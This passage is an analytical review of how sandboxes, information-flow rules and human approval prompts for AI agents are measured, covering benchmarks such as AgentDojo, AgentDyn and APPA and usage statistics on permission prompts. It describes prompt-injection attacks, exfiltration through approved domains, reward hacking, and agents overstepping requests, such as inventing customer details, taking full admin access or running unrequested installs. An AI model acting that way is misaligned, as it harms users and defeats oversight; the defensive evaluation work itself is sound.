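Agents often succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks without changing anything. The gap between an agent's best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points.

Boundary-Bench's three attempts per task are enough to show that the strict policy causes losses, but not to rank the agents by the size of their losses. The variation between repeated runs implies a margin of error of roughly two to five points on each loss. Claude Sonnet 5's loss of 18.3 points and Luna's 18.0 are therefore indistinguishable. On the 82 possible tasks, Grok's loss of 2.4 points and Sol's 3.2 could be due to chance.

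Four of the 12 pairs did better on these tasks under the strict policy than under the non-root policy, although the strict policy also removes root access. This is probably noise too.

An evaluator can estimate this noise by rerunning the control condition with nothing changed. Liu and Han did this when comparing harnesses and found that a rerun changed the outcome of about 13% of tasks in their harder set of 45. They calculated that a comparison with one run per condition would need 447 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about five points. With only 45 tasks and the rate of disagreement they observed, no difference would have an 80% chance of being detected. Large losses from a sandbox are easier to detect, but a small trial that finds no significant loss doesn't show that the sandbox causes none.

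Averaging repeated attempts reduces the noise in results on the chosen tasks, but it doesn't make those tasks more typical. All of Boundary-Bench's results come from one benchmark, and many of its tasks involve installing software, which the strict policy makes difficult. An agent that edits code in a project with everything already installed might lose far fewer tasks.

The models are also no longer the newest. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* listed GPT-6 Astra at 87.4% in September 2026, above the best unrestricted result in Boundary-Bench. Newer models may be better at finding workarounds, which could reduce the number of lost tasks without reducing the cost.

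### The missing measurement of security

Davidovich and colleagues measured how many tasks agents lost under the policies, but not how much harm the policies prevented. Like Claude Code's default sandbox, the strict policy limits writing far more than reading, so a hijacked agent could still read passwords and send them out through an approved domain. One such domain is `amazonaws.com`, where anyone can rent storage.

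Blocking a website doesn't necessarily block its contents, because an approved site may host the same files. One task needed a model from Hugging Face, which the policy blocked. In their own solution, the researchers downloaded identical files from Amazon's servers, which was a legitimate way to finish the task.

Other experiments suggest that sandboxes can prevent a lot of harm. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested a series of protections on a benchmark of 313 cases. Adding an operating-system sandbox as the final layer cut the share of successful attacks from 30.8% to 7.7%. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) attacked four agents and found that a correctly built sandbox stopped every attack of the kind it was meant to stop, while partial versions stopped only some.

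Limiting which files agents can see can also reduce overreach when there is no attacker. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), agents exploited flaws in their tests in 6.5% of runs. The rate fell to 4.1% when they could see only the files the task required.

These experiments used different agents, tasks and limits, so dividing the tasks lost in Boundary-Bench by the attacks prevented in these experiments wouldn't show how many tasks are lost per attack prevented. Measuring that would require planting attacks in some of the tasks and running them under the same three policies. The result might favor a looser sandbox than the strict policy, or a tighter one that also restricts reading.

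## Measuring the cost of rules on single actions

A sandbox controls which servers an agent can reach, but not what it sends them, which could be the report its user asked for or a stolen password. A more selective form of containment checks each tool call against a policy before the harness runs it. The policy can depend on who would receive the data and whether text from an untrusted source could have influenced the agent.

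In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) trace this idea to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, which called for an authorization check on every access to a resource. Checking only the first access isn't enough because circumstances change afterward, which is much the same reason that a phone's saved answers go wrong.

### How labels follow an email

Many of these policies use information-flow control. Each piece of data carries labels, anything derived from the data inherits them, and a rule compares the labels with what a tool call would do.

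Agents typically use two labels. One marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything that draws on untrusted data is untrusted. The other lists who may read the data. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the example of an employee who asks an agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to send the top email in the mailbox to an attacker. Suppose the employee is Ana, the manager is Ben, and the harness allows the agent to send data only if it made that decision before reading anything untrusted, or if every recipient may already read the data. The task then goes like this:

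1. Ana's request is trusted, and the agent searches her mailbox.
2. It reads two emails that Ana and Ben may both see, and one from an outsider that only Ana may see. Everything the agent produces from now on is untrusted, and only Ana may read it.
3. The planted instruction works, and the agent asks to send the top email to the attacker. The agent has read untrusted text and the attacker isn't a permitted reader, so the harness blocks the call or asks Ana.
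4. The agent then asks to send the summary to Ben. Ana wanted this, but the harness stops it too, because Ben isn't a permitted reader of the third email.

With false blocks like the one at step 4, these rules reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Costa and colleagues built a system called FIDES to avoid some of these blocks. It stores untrusted text in variables, so the main model receives only a variable's name. A second model, which has no tools, writes the summary into another variable, and the main model passes that variable to the email tool. Since the main model never read the planted text, its decision to write to Ben is still trusted. The attacker can distort the summary but can't choose who receives it.

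This doesn't work if the agent must read the hidden text to decide what to do next, as when a user asks it to complete today's tasks in a to-do app. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data-dependent. FIDES can reveal the text to the main model, but the harness then treats the agent's later decisions as untrusted. The protection also depends on correct data labels and a correctly written policy.

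### The three AgentDojo measures

To measure both the cost and the benefit of such defenses, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built a benchmark of 97 tasks involving office work, Slack, travel and banking. They paired each task with every attacker goal in the same setting. For example, 40 office tasks and six attacker goals make 240 attacked cases, and the four settings together have 629. They defined three measures:

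- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task without any harmful side effects.
- **Attack success rate** is the share of attacked cases in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

Ordinary code scores the results by inspecting the mailbox, bank account or calendar afterwards. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a model as the judge because a successful injection might fool the judge too.

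A low attack success rate means little without the other two measures. Debenedetti and colleagues found that weaker models were often harder to attack, partly because they couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions even when they tried. Defenses can also lower the rate by making an agent less able to complete tasks. *CT0* (2026) reports that one guard cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but also cut completed harmless tasks from 23 to 13 out of 32. With another guard, only two attacks succeeded and the agent still completed 22 tasks, so most of the first guard's losses were avoidable.

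### What the rules cost

FIDES and CaMeL, both from 2025, were among the first designs of this kind with a measured loss in performance. CaMeL turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads any outside material, so planted text can't add steps. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that such designs reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%.

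With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in the benchmark. It completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same rules when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. With the rules switched off, hiding text in variables lowered completion by only 6.3%, so any larger loss comes mostly from blocked calls.

The tradeoff was poor in a later system, *SPA* (2026). Turning on information-flow control lowered benign utility on AgentDojo from 53.0% to 29.0%, while successful attacks fell from four to zero in 949 attempts. The rules blocked about 53% of the agent's plans, typically because a plan passed untrusted text to a tool that required trusted input.

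Rules don't always reduce utility. *Environment Steering* (2026) reports that rules on data flow raised average task success on AgentDojo by 12.7% and lowered attack success by 23.7%. A rule can help an agent finish its task by keeping an attacker from distracting it. The model Kimi K2.5 was already nearly perfect without protection, and the rules blocked some of its safe actions.

#### Tasks that change along the way

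AgentDojo favors designs that plan in advance, because only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, wrote 60 tasks that all require this, with 560 attacked cases. Each task also includes a legitimate instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page telling the shopper to log in first. These are some of their results with GPT-4o:

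| Protection | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: |
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent, which adjusts the permitted tools during the task | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT, which plans first but can approve changes | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| PromptGuard2, which screens the text an agent reads | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |

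CaMeL completed no tasks, so its perfect security has no value here. Utility under attack needs its own column because PromptGuard2 appears to leave utility unchanged until someone attacks. It then discards the whole document containing the planted text, including the parts the agent needs.

These results are a worst case for systems that plan in advance, and AgentDojo is close to a best case. An organization choosing a system should find out what share of its own tasks are data-dependent and count the work of writing policies, which none of the three measures covers. *AutoDojo* (2026) left CaMeL out of its tests on AgentDyn because CaMeL needs extensive policies for each group of tasks.

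The choice of attacks also affects how worthwhile a defense appears. Li and colleagues concentrated on older models because developers had probably trained newer ones on this well-known style of attack. If a model already resists every attack in a benchmark, a defense can only lower the model's score. A fixed set of old attacks may therefore understate a defense's benefit. It may also overstate the defense's security, because real attackers can adapt.

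#### Giving the agent a way forward

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce the losses by helping the agent recover from a block. The system lists what would make the blocked call acceptable, such as completing an earlier step or getting approval for that one call. The agent can also read untrusted material in a temporary copy of its conversation. The copy returns only fields in a fixed format, such as a ticket number and severity level, and the harness then discards the copy.

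On APPA's own benchmark, Bench-Corp, which contains 20 office workflows, APPA completed 88% to 90% of tasks, depending on the model, and no attack succeeded in 600 runs. Control versions without enforcement completed 90.0% to 92.5%, but 30.0% to 39.5% of attacks succeeded. Enforcement therefore reduced completion by a few percentage points at most, largely because of APPA's recovery features. With GPT-5.6 Luna, completion fell from 88% to 35.0% without the list of remedies and to 56.5% without the temporary copies, though attacks still failed.

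On AgentThreatBench, a benchmark made by others, APPA completed 64.2% to 76.7% of tasks, again without a successful attack. Kravchenko and colleagues also tested two versions of FIDES, which completed 36% to 46% of tasks on Bench-Corp and let 26% to 35% of attacks succeed. The policies they gave FIDES lacked many of the rules that Bench-Corp tests, such as the required order of steps, so these results don't show that FIDES itself is weak. On AgentThreatBench under ordinary instructions, one FIDES version completed more tasks than APPA with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash (72.5% to 64.2%), but it let 0.8% of attacks succeed.

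APPA stopped every attack in 1,320 runs, but those runs repeated only 44 task designs. If the designs were a random sample of real work, finding no failures in 44 would still be compatible with failures on almost 7% of new designs.

#### Completing a task safely

In customer service, an agent can complete a task and break a rule on the way, even if nobody attacks it. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, therefore split the success rate in two:

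- Safe success rate = tasks completed without breaking a rule ÷ all tasks.
- Unsafe success rate = tasks completed while breaking at least one rule ÷ all tasks.

They used simulated airline and shop tasks with rules such as verifying a customer's identity before changing a booking. In the protected version, the same model also planned each step and checked each action against the rules before it ran:

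| Model and setting | Safe success, unprotected to protected | Unsafe success, unprotected to protected | Tokens used |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | --: |
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% to 0.0% | 22.7% to 23.3% | 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 0.0% to 0.6% | 21.2% to 20.9% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% to 4.7% | 28.0% to 20.7% | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 2.6% to 2.9% | 2.3% to 2.6% | 2.0 times |

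The protected agents used at least twice as many tokens, with almost no gain in safe success. Part of that increase comes from the planning step, so the checks alone would use fewer tokens.

Sah and colleagues report that the checker blocked 94% of rule-breaking actions by GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, but nearly all of that model's successes there still broke a rule. The harness let an action through after three rejections, but this happened in only 28 runs, too few to explain the result. The checker probably missed many of the most common violations, which involved made-up customer details. As with phone apps, the number of blocked actions is a poor measure of safety.

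They also conclude that agents rarely recover from a block, but this may be due more to the models than to the checks. Runs in which the only problem was a rejection by the checker succeeded 18.7% of the time, not much less than the 21.3% for runs with no rejections or errors. When a run also included a technical error, such as an invalid tool call, the success rate fell to 7.7%. Both models were small, and the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no independent replication.

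### Counting approvals as well as tasks

A harness can ask a person about a call that breaks the rule instead of blocking it. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations missed the main benefit of labels, which is that the harness needs to ask less often. They propose two measures, both based on the number of calls in a run that break the rule and so need approval:

- Approval load = the total number of such calls across all completed tasks.
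- TCR@k = tasks completed with at most *k* such calls each ÷ all tasks.

TCR stands for task completion rate. TCR@0 is the share of tasks an agent completes without help, and TCR@∞ is the share it completes when a person approves everything.

Suppose two agents attempt the same five tasks. One asks before every action with consequences, and the other asks only when the labels break the rule. In this invented example, the numbers are requests for approval:

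| Task | Asks every time | Asks based on labels |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Summarize today's calendar | Completed, 0 | Completed, 0 |
| Send the manager a message the user wrote | Completed, 1 | Completed, 0 |
| Book the hotel with the best reviews | Completed, 1 | Completed, 1 |
| Do ten jobs listed in an email | Completed, 10 | Completed, 10 |
| Move a meeting and tell three guests | Completed, 3 | Failed, 6 |

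The measures come out as follows:

| Measure | Asks every time | Asks based on labels |
| :-- | --: | --: |
| TCR@0 | 20% | 40% |
| TCR@1 | 60% | 60% |
| TCR@3 | 80% | 60% |
| TCR@∞ | 100% | 80% |
| Approval load | 15 | 11 |

Kolluri and colleagues object that earlier work compared the protected agent's TCR@0 with the unprotected agent's TCR@∞. Here that would be 40% against 100%, so the labels would appear to lower the completion rate by 60 percentage points. When both agents have the same approval limit, the labels raise the rate from 20% to 40% with no approvals and lower it from 100% to 80% with unlimited approvals.

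The objection is fair if the unprotected agent would have to ask a person. It doesn't apply to someone who would otherwise turn off permission checks, because their agent would complete every task without asking. For them, 40% against 100% is the right comparison, as long as it also includes the harm the labels prevent.

#### An agent that plans around the rules

Kolluri and colleagues also built an agent called PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES. It tells the model what the labels and rules are, so that the model can look for a plan that needs fewer approvals. It also makes the model explain why it needs to read hidden text before doing so. They tested it on AgentDojo's 97 tasks without attacks, averaging five runs:

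| Model | Agent | TCR@0 | TCR@1 | TCR@∞ | Approval load |
| :-- | :-- | --: | --: | --: | --: |
| GPT-4o | Asks every time | 28.0% | 63.1% | 72.2% | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o | Labels only | 38.4% | 66.6% | 72.2% | 39.4 |
| GPT-4o | FIDES | 50.3% | 54.6% | 56.3% | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o | PRUDENTIA | 42.5% | 58.4% | 61.4% | 23.8 |
| GPT-5 | Asks every time | 35.1% | 63.2% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| GPT-5 | Labels only | 43.4% | 66.2% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
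| GPT-5 | FIDES | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| GPT-5 | PRUDENTIA | 72.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

With GPT-5, the older comparison would show a 15-point loss for FIDES (57.1% against 72.3%). But with equal numbers of approvals, FIDES does better than the agent that asks every time. PRUDENTIA completes as many tasks with no approvals as that agent does with unlimited approvals.

PRUDENTIA did less well with GPT-4o, where it needed three times as many approvals as FIDES. This contradicts the researchers' claim that PRUDENTIA consistently lowers approval load. But FIDES's low figure is partly misleading, because approval load counts only completed tasks, and FIDES completed far fewer than the agent that asks every time.

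PRUDENTIA is also expensive, at 3.9 to 6.3 cents per task with GPT-4o, compared with 0.4 to 1.1 cents for labels alone. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce this cost, but *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that stronger protection consistently takes more time and tokens.

On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use websites, PRUDENTIA stopped every attack and needed no approvals. But the user's task was always to comment on a post or upvote it, which an agent can do without reading anything untrusted.

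#### One approval instead of ten

PRUDENTIA can ask a person to vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each action based on it. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email listing ten tasks, each requiring a restricted tool. The agent needs ten approvals if it reads the email without asking, but if the user first confirms that the email is trustworthy, it can read the email and do all ten tasks without asking again. In the invented example above, this approach would cut the approval load from 11 to 2 and raise TCR@1 from 60% to 80%.

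Approving all ten actions at once is a bigger decision than approving any one of them. Suppose an attacker has added an eleventh item that forwards the user's contacts. A user who approves each action separately gets a chance to refuse that one, but a user who gives a single approval has to find the extra item in the email and realize that the agent will act on it. Approval load counts the single approval as one request, the same as a request to send one message, so evaluators should also record how much each approval permits.

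### Whether a person would approve every flagged call

Both measures assume that a person approves every flagged call in a successful run. Kolluri and colleagues consider this reasonable because these runs contain no attacks and end with the task completed. They leave failed runs out of the approval load because a person would probably notice that the agent was getting nowhere and stop it.

However, a successful run can include a call that a careful person should refuse. In one of Sah and colleagues' shop tasks, a customer didn't want to give the details needed to find an account. The agent invented the name John Doe and the postcode 12345, the simulated shop accepted them, and the benchmark recorded a success. If the harness had flagged that call, a person should have refused it, but TCR@∞ would still count the task as completed.

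People also refuse harmless requests by mistake. If someone wrongly refuses one in 20, and each refusal ends the task, a task that needs ten approvals succeeds about 60% of the time, but TCR@∞ counts it as a certain success. These mistakes most affect the agent that asks every time, so accounting for them might make labels look better.

Approving harmful calls by mistake weakens security. Kolluri and colleagues report no successful attacks on AgentDojo partly because they assume that a person would stop any harmful call the harness flags. They also assume that this person approves everything in the harmless runs. A real person who always clicks "allow" would behave as assumed in the harmless runs but would also approve every harmful call the harness flags. If GPT-4o's 37.8% attack success rate on AgentDyn came entirely from calls that a person had to review, and that person approved one in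 five, 7.6% of attacks would still succeed.

Leaving out failed runs also undercounts the reviewer's work. In the invented example, the agent with labels made six requests on the task it failed. Including them raises its total from 11 to 17, more than the 15 for the agent that asks every time. A person might have stopped the run after two or three requests, but would still have had to read those. Evaluators can report requests from failed runs separately. They can also repeat the calculation with different reviewer error rates for harmless and harmful calls to test how much the results depend on the reviewer.

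A low approval load also doesn't mean that an agent needs little supervision. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that labels can replace human approval as a defense against attacks but not against the model's own mistakes. When Claude gave itself full administrative control instead of read-only access to billing, it was acting on a trusted user's request. A rule based on trust labels would have allowed the call without human approval unless the agent had already read something untrusted.

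## Reading approval rates and other usage records from deployed agents

Approval load measures how often an agent has to ask for approval, on the assumption that someone gives the right answer. Companies that sell agents can see how people answer, because the harness can log every prompt, click and interruption. These logs cover real work, and far more people than any experiment. But users choose their own settings, and the logs don't record why someone clicked.

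### How long agents run, and who lets them

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. It measures how long Claude worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and barely changed. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January, then fell somewhat.

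Turn length is a rough measure of autonomy because a faster model shortens the turn without giving the user more control. The number of users also doubled between January and mid-February, which can shift a percentile of turn length even if nobody changes their habits.

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, partly because the longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model. The smooth growth is reasonable evidence that something besides the model was changing, but it doesn't show how much more autonomy would be safe. Anthropic also cites an estimate by the evaluation organization METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that five hours of human work can't be compared with 45 minutes of an agent's running time.

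People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

People may become more willing to skip approvals as they gain experience, but the same figures would appear if the people who kept using the product differed from those who stopped. The data covered only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to skip approvals from the start. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have to follow the same people from their first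 session.

Counting interruptions per turn can also make experienced users seem more watchful if their turns are longer. For example, if their turns average two minutes and beginners' turns average one, nine interruptions per 100 turns is 4.5 per 100 minutes, slightly fewer than the beginners' five.

The reported reasons for interrupting Claude have little to do with safety. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, hanging or excessive (17%). Anthropic lists five reasons, which account for only about two-thirds of interruptions, and none of them is stopping a dangerous action.

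Reading the conversations can show why a user interrupted an agent. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of public coding sessions, includes one in which a user asked for a change to a README file and the agent began running installation commands instead. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. A log of interruptions would record this response to overreach the same way it records an impatient user stopping a slow task.

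Public sessions also have a selection problem, because people working on confidential code, where a leak would do the most harm, are unlikely to publish theirs. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), for example, combines 5,785 sessions from *SWE-chat*, where developers opted in, with 14,789 that developers had stored in public projects.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that its customers had built. A human seemed to be involved in 73% of them, but that figure is probably too high because Claude classified the calls and sometimes marked human involvement where there was none. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, even though complex tasks give people more to check. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, but at that rate an agent that makes 500 calls would take about four irreversible actions. The researchers also couldn't tell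 real actions from tests.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in an August article it put the figure at 97%. It conceded there that most prompts are probably for safe commands, but argued that such a high rate suggests many users approve by reflex.

The rate alone can't support this. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refuses only the dangerous ones approves 99.9%. Here are four imaginary reviewers who each answer 10,000 prompts, ten of them dangerous:

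| Reviewer | Harmless prompts refused | Dangerous prompts refused | Approval rate |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: |
| Makes no mistakes | 0 | 10 | 99.9% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Reads carefully, but often wants a different approach | 290 | 10 | 97% |
| Refuses 300 prompts at random | About 300 | Usually 0 | 97% |

The last two have the same approval rate, although one catches every dangerous command and the other almost none. The general relationship is:

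Approval rate = share of harmless prompts × share of those approved + share of dangerous prompts × share of those approved

When only 0.1% of the commands people review are dangerous, approving all the dangerous ones instead of rejecting them raises the approval rate by just 0.1 percentage points. The rate therefore depends almost entirely on how often people reject harmless commands.

The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, or Claude may have started proposing better commands. The mix of users may also have changed after Anthropic introduced auto mode in March, which gave people who disliked prompts another way to avoid them. Because the rate is a share of prompts, someone who answers 1,000 of them counts 100 times as much as someone who answers ten.

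Logs could provide better evidence of inattention if they recorded how long each prompt stayed on the screen. Someone who approves a 40-line script in half a second hasn't read it. A more direct test is to plant dangerous requests and count how many people approve them, as Anthropic did in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers.

#### Why people reject plans more often

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic cites this as a sign that people scrutinize plans more. The difference does show that users don't automatically approve everything.

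A plan contains more to object to than a single command. If a plan has 16 steps and the user has an independent 3% chance of objecting to each, they will reject 39% of plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶) even if they review each step no more carefully than they would a single command. People may also reject a plan because they want to revise it. To compare fairly how much attention users pay to plans and to single-command prompts, an evaluator would need to plant the same dangerous step in both.

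### Rules and settings that remove the prompt

An approval rate leaves out every action that never produced a prompt, and users have turned off many prompts. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version in June 2026 had written a standing rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Anthropic also reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had a rule nearly as broad, such as one for `python`.

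It is unclear whether the last two figures are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. Nearly half of active users had removed most of the protection that prompts offer if the figures cover everyone, or about a quarter if they cover only users with a rule. Either way, the problem was widespread, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

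Sixty-two percent of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure counts someone who once stopped Claude from asking about a test command the same as someone who works without checks every day. The share of interactive sessions that start with checks bypassed, 25%, is more informative. Some of these sessions presumably ran in containers or virtual machines, where Anthropic considers bypassing acceptable, so an evaluator would also need to know how many were isolated.

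A user's settings may not reflect a deliberate choice. The security company UpGuard, which collected 18,470 Claude configuration files from public GitHub projects, notes that Claude Code itself may offer a rule allowing any Python script or any web address. A user who accepts may have wanted to allow only the command on the screen. In Cursor, another programming tool, a permission prompt appeared with the box for turning on automated review already ticked. A reply on Cursor's behalf in the forum thread *Run mode not respected* confirmed that clicking "Run" with the box ticked changed the user's general setting, and acknowledged that this wasn't clear enough about consent.

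Outside researchers can also study the agent settings files that developers leave in public projects. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) suggests using them to compare projects that grant agents a lot of autonomy with projects that supervise agents closely. These files show what an agent was allowed to do, but not how often it did so. They are also an unusual sample because, as UpGuard notes, developers don't normally publish their local settings.

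### The 84% fall in prompts, and figures from other companies

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% among the company's own staff. The baseline was manual approval of nearly every edit and command, so a team that already had many standing approval rules would have fewer prompts to eliminate.

A sandbox should also change the approval rate, even if people review as before. Suppose users refuse 30 of 1,000 prompts, and the sandbox removes 840 prompts that they would have approved. They now refuse 30 of 160, and the approval rate drops from 97% to 81%. If the rate stayed at 97%, the sandbox would be removing the same proportion of the prompts people would refuse as of those they would approve. Removing some of the prompts they would refuse would be fine, because a command that is dangerous outside the sandbox may be safe inside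 it.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports an 84% reduction in permission prompts with the sandbox and a 93% approval rate, but it doesn't give separate approval rates with and without the sandbox. Comparing those two rates would show whether the remaining prompts were worth a person's time.

OpenAI and Cursor have published similar-looking figures, but they count different things:

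| Source | Figure | What it counts |
| :-- | --: | :-- |
| Anthropic | 97% | Permission prompts that users approved |
| Trębacz and colleagues | 99.1% | Requests to leave the sandbox that OpenAI's automated reviewer approved |
| Cursor | About 4% | Actions its automated reviewer blocked, out of those it reviewed |
| Cursor | About 7% | Chats with at least one interruption under automated review |
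| Cursor | About 40% | Actions blocked earlier at some business customers |
| Gusto, a software company | About 10% | Claude Code sessions in which auto mode blocked something |

The 99.1% describes a model's decisions, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI's users are more permissive than Anthropic's. Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on requests that users had approved. The result shows that the reviewer rarely blocks requests that users would approve, but if some of those users approved without reading, the reviewer was sometimes wrong to agree with them.

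Gomes and McPeak report the Cursor figures in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, where they give the 40% as context for the 7%. The comparison exaggerates the improvement because the 40% is a share of actions at selected customers, while the 7% is a share of chats among all users of the new mode. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent often tries something else without interrupting anyone.

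The Gusto figure can't show that auto mode is effective or that it avoids slowing down legitimate tasks, although *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) cites it as evidence of both. Anthropic measured a false-block rate of 0.4% per action in March. At that rate, false blocks alone would occur in 10% of sessions with 26 actions each. Someone has to read a sample of the blocked actions to find out how many were blocked correctly.

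Vorwerck also reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with automated review than with manual approval. The first figure measures time and the second counts stops, so the larger number doesn't show that Codex's reviewer saves more attention than Claude's auto mode.

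### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the harm done under manual approval and in auto mode. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action at severity 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. In auto mode the share was 2.4%, and it was also lower than under manual approval at every other severity level the company tested.

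These are shares of flagged sessions, and the result could reverse across all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions, 63 of the flagged manual sessions would contain serious harm, compared with 72 in auto mode. Flagging rates could differ if, for example, the systems flag attempts that auto mode then blocks. Anthropic doesn't report the flagging rates, so readers can't tell whether the result reverses. It also doesn't report how many sessions it graded, so they can't calculate a margin of error.

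The two groups also did different work. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode and checks each tool call by hand when he works on production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents because more is at stake.

Differences in the work done in each mode could in principle explain the whole gap. Suppose serious harm occurs in 10% of flagged sessions that touch production and in 1% of the others, whichever mode the user chose. If 59% of the manual sessions and 16% of the auto mode sessions touch production, the overall rates are 6.3% and 2.4%. That would be a very large difference in the work, so it may well not explain all of the gap. Auto mode sessions also tend to run longer, which gives the agent more opportunities to do harm and would bias the comparison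 against auto mode.

Even if the gap is real, human review may not be the cause. In manual mode, a broad rule for `python` lets commands run without anyone seeing them, whereas auto mode ignores such rules and checks the commands. Some of the harm in "manually approved" sessions may therefore come from actions that nobody reviewed. Any such harm is relevant to a company choosing which default to ship, because these rules are part of how manual mode works in practice, but it makes the 6.3% too pessimistic for someone deciding whether to read each command carefully.

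### Whether auto mode gets more work done

Anthropic reports that among business customers who adopted auto mode, users of the mode "ship about 25% more PRs". A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project, which others usually review before merging. The article doesn't define "ship", so the figure could refer to PRs submitted or merged.

The difference matters because an agent that runs unattended can easily submit more changes. One engineer told Vorwerck about an agent that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests, which all still needed review in the morning. Suppose a team used to submit 100 changes a month and merge 80. If it now submits 125 and merges 64% of them, it still merges 80, but its reviewers have 25 more to read.

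The article also doesn't say whom it compared these users with. People who use agents the most have the most to gain from fewer prompts, so they may have adopted auto mode first and would have submitted more changes anyway. Comparing the same people before and after they switched would help, but models and habits change over the same weeks. For example, better models could explain two changes Anthropic found in its own staff's use of Claude between August and December 2025: interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, and Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

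### What random assignment would add

A company can avoid most of these problems by choosing each user's starting mode at random. The two groups would then have the same projects, experience and caution on average, so a later difference in harm or output would come from the mode. Randomizing people is better than randomizing sessions, because a standing rule or a habit picked up in one session carries over to the next.

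Participants would have to be free to switch modes, and the company should still count them in their original group. Otherwise the people who leave auto mode for dangerous work would distort the comparison again. Counting them this way makes the effect look smaller. Suppose serious harm occurs in 10 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 5 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, and 30% of each group switches. If those who switch do similar work to everyone else, the measured rates will be 8.5 per 100,000 for the group assigned to manual mode and 6.5 for the group assigned to auto mode.

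The company would also need to grade a large random sample of all sessions, instead of only flagged ones, because serious harm is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of serious harm from one session in 10,000 to one in 25,000, a trial needs about 300,000 sessions in each group, and more if a few people account for many of them. A large vendor could do this, since Anthropic has analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people for another study.

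Anthropic could have used the change of default in August 2026 to run a randomized trial, by moving a random half of accounts a month before the rest. Usage records have become harder to compare since then, because the people who still answer prompts by hand are increasingly those who chose to. If their approval rate is lower than 97%, that may only mean that the more careful users kept answering prompts by hand.

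## Testing whether people who supervise agents make informed grants

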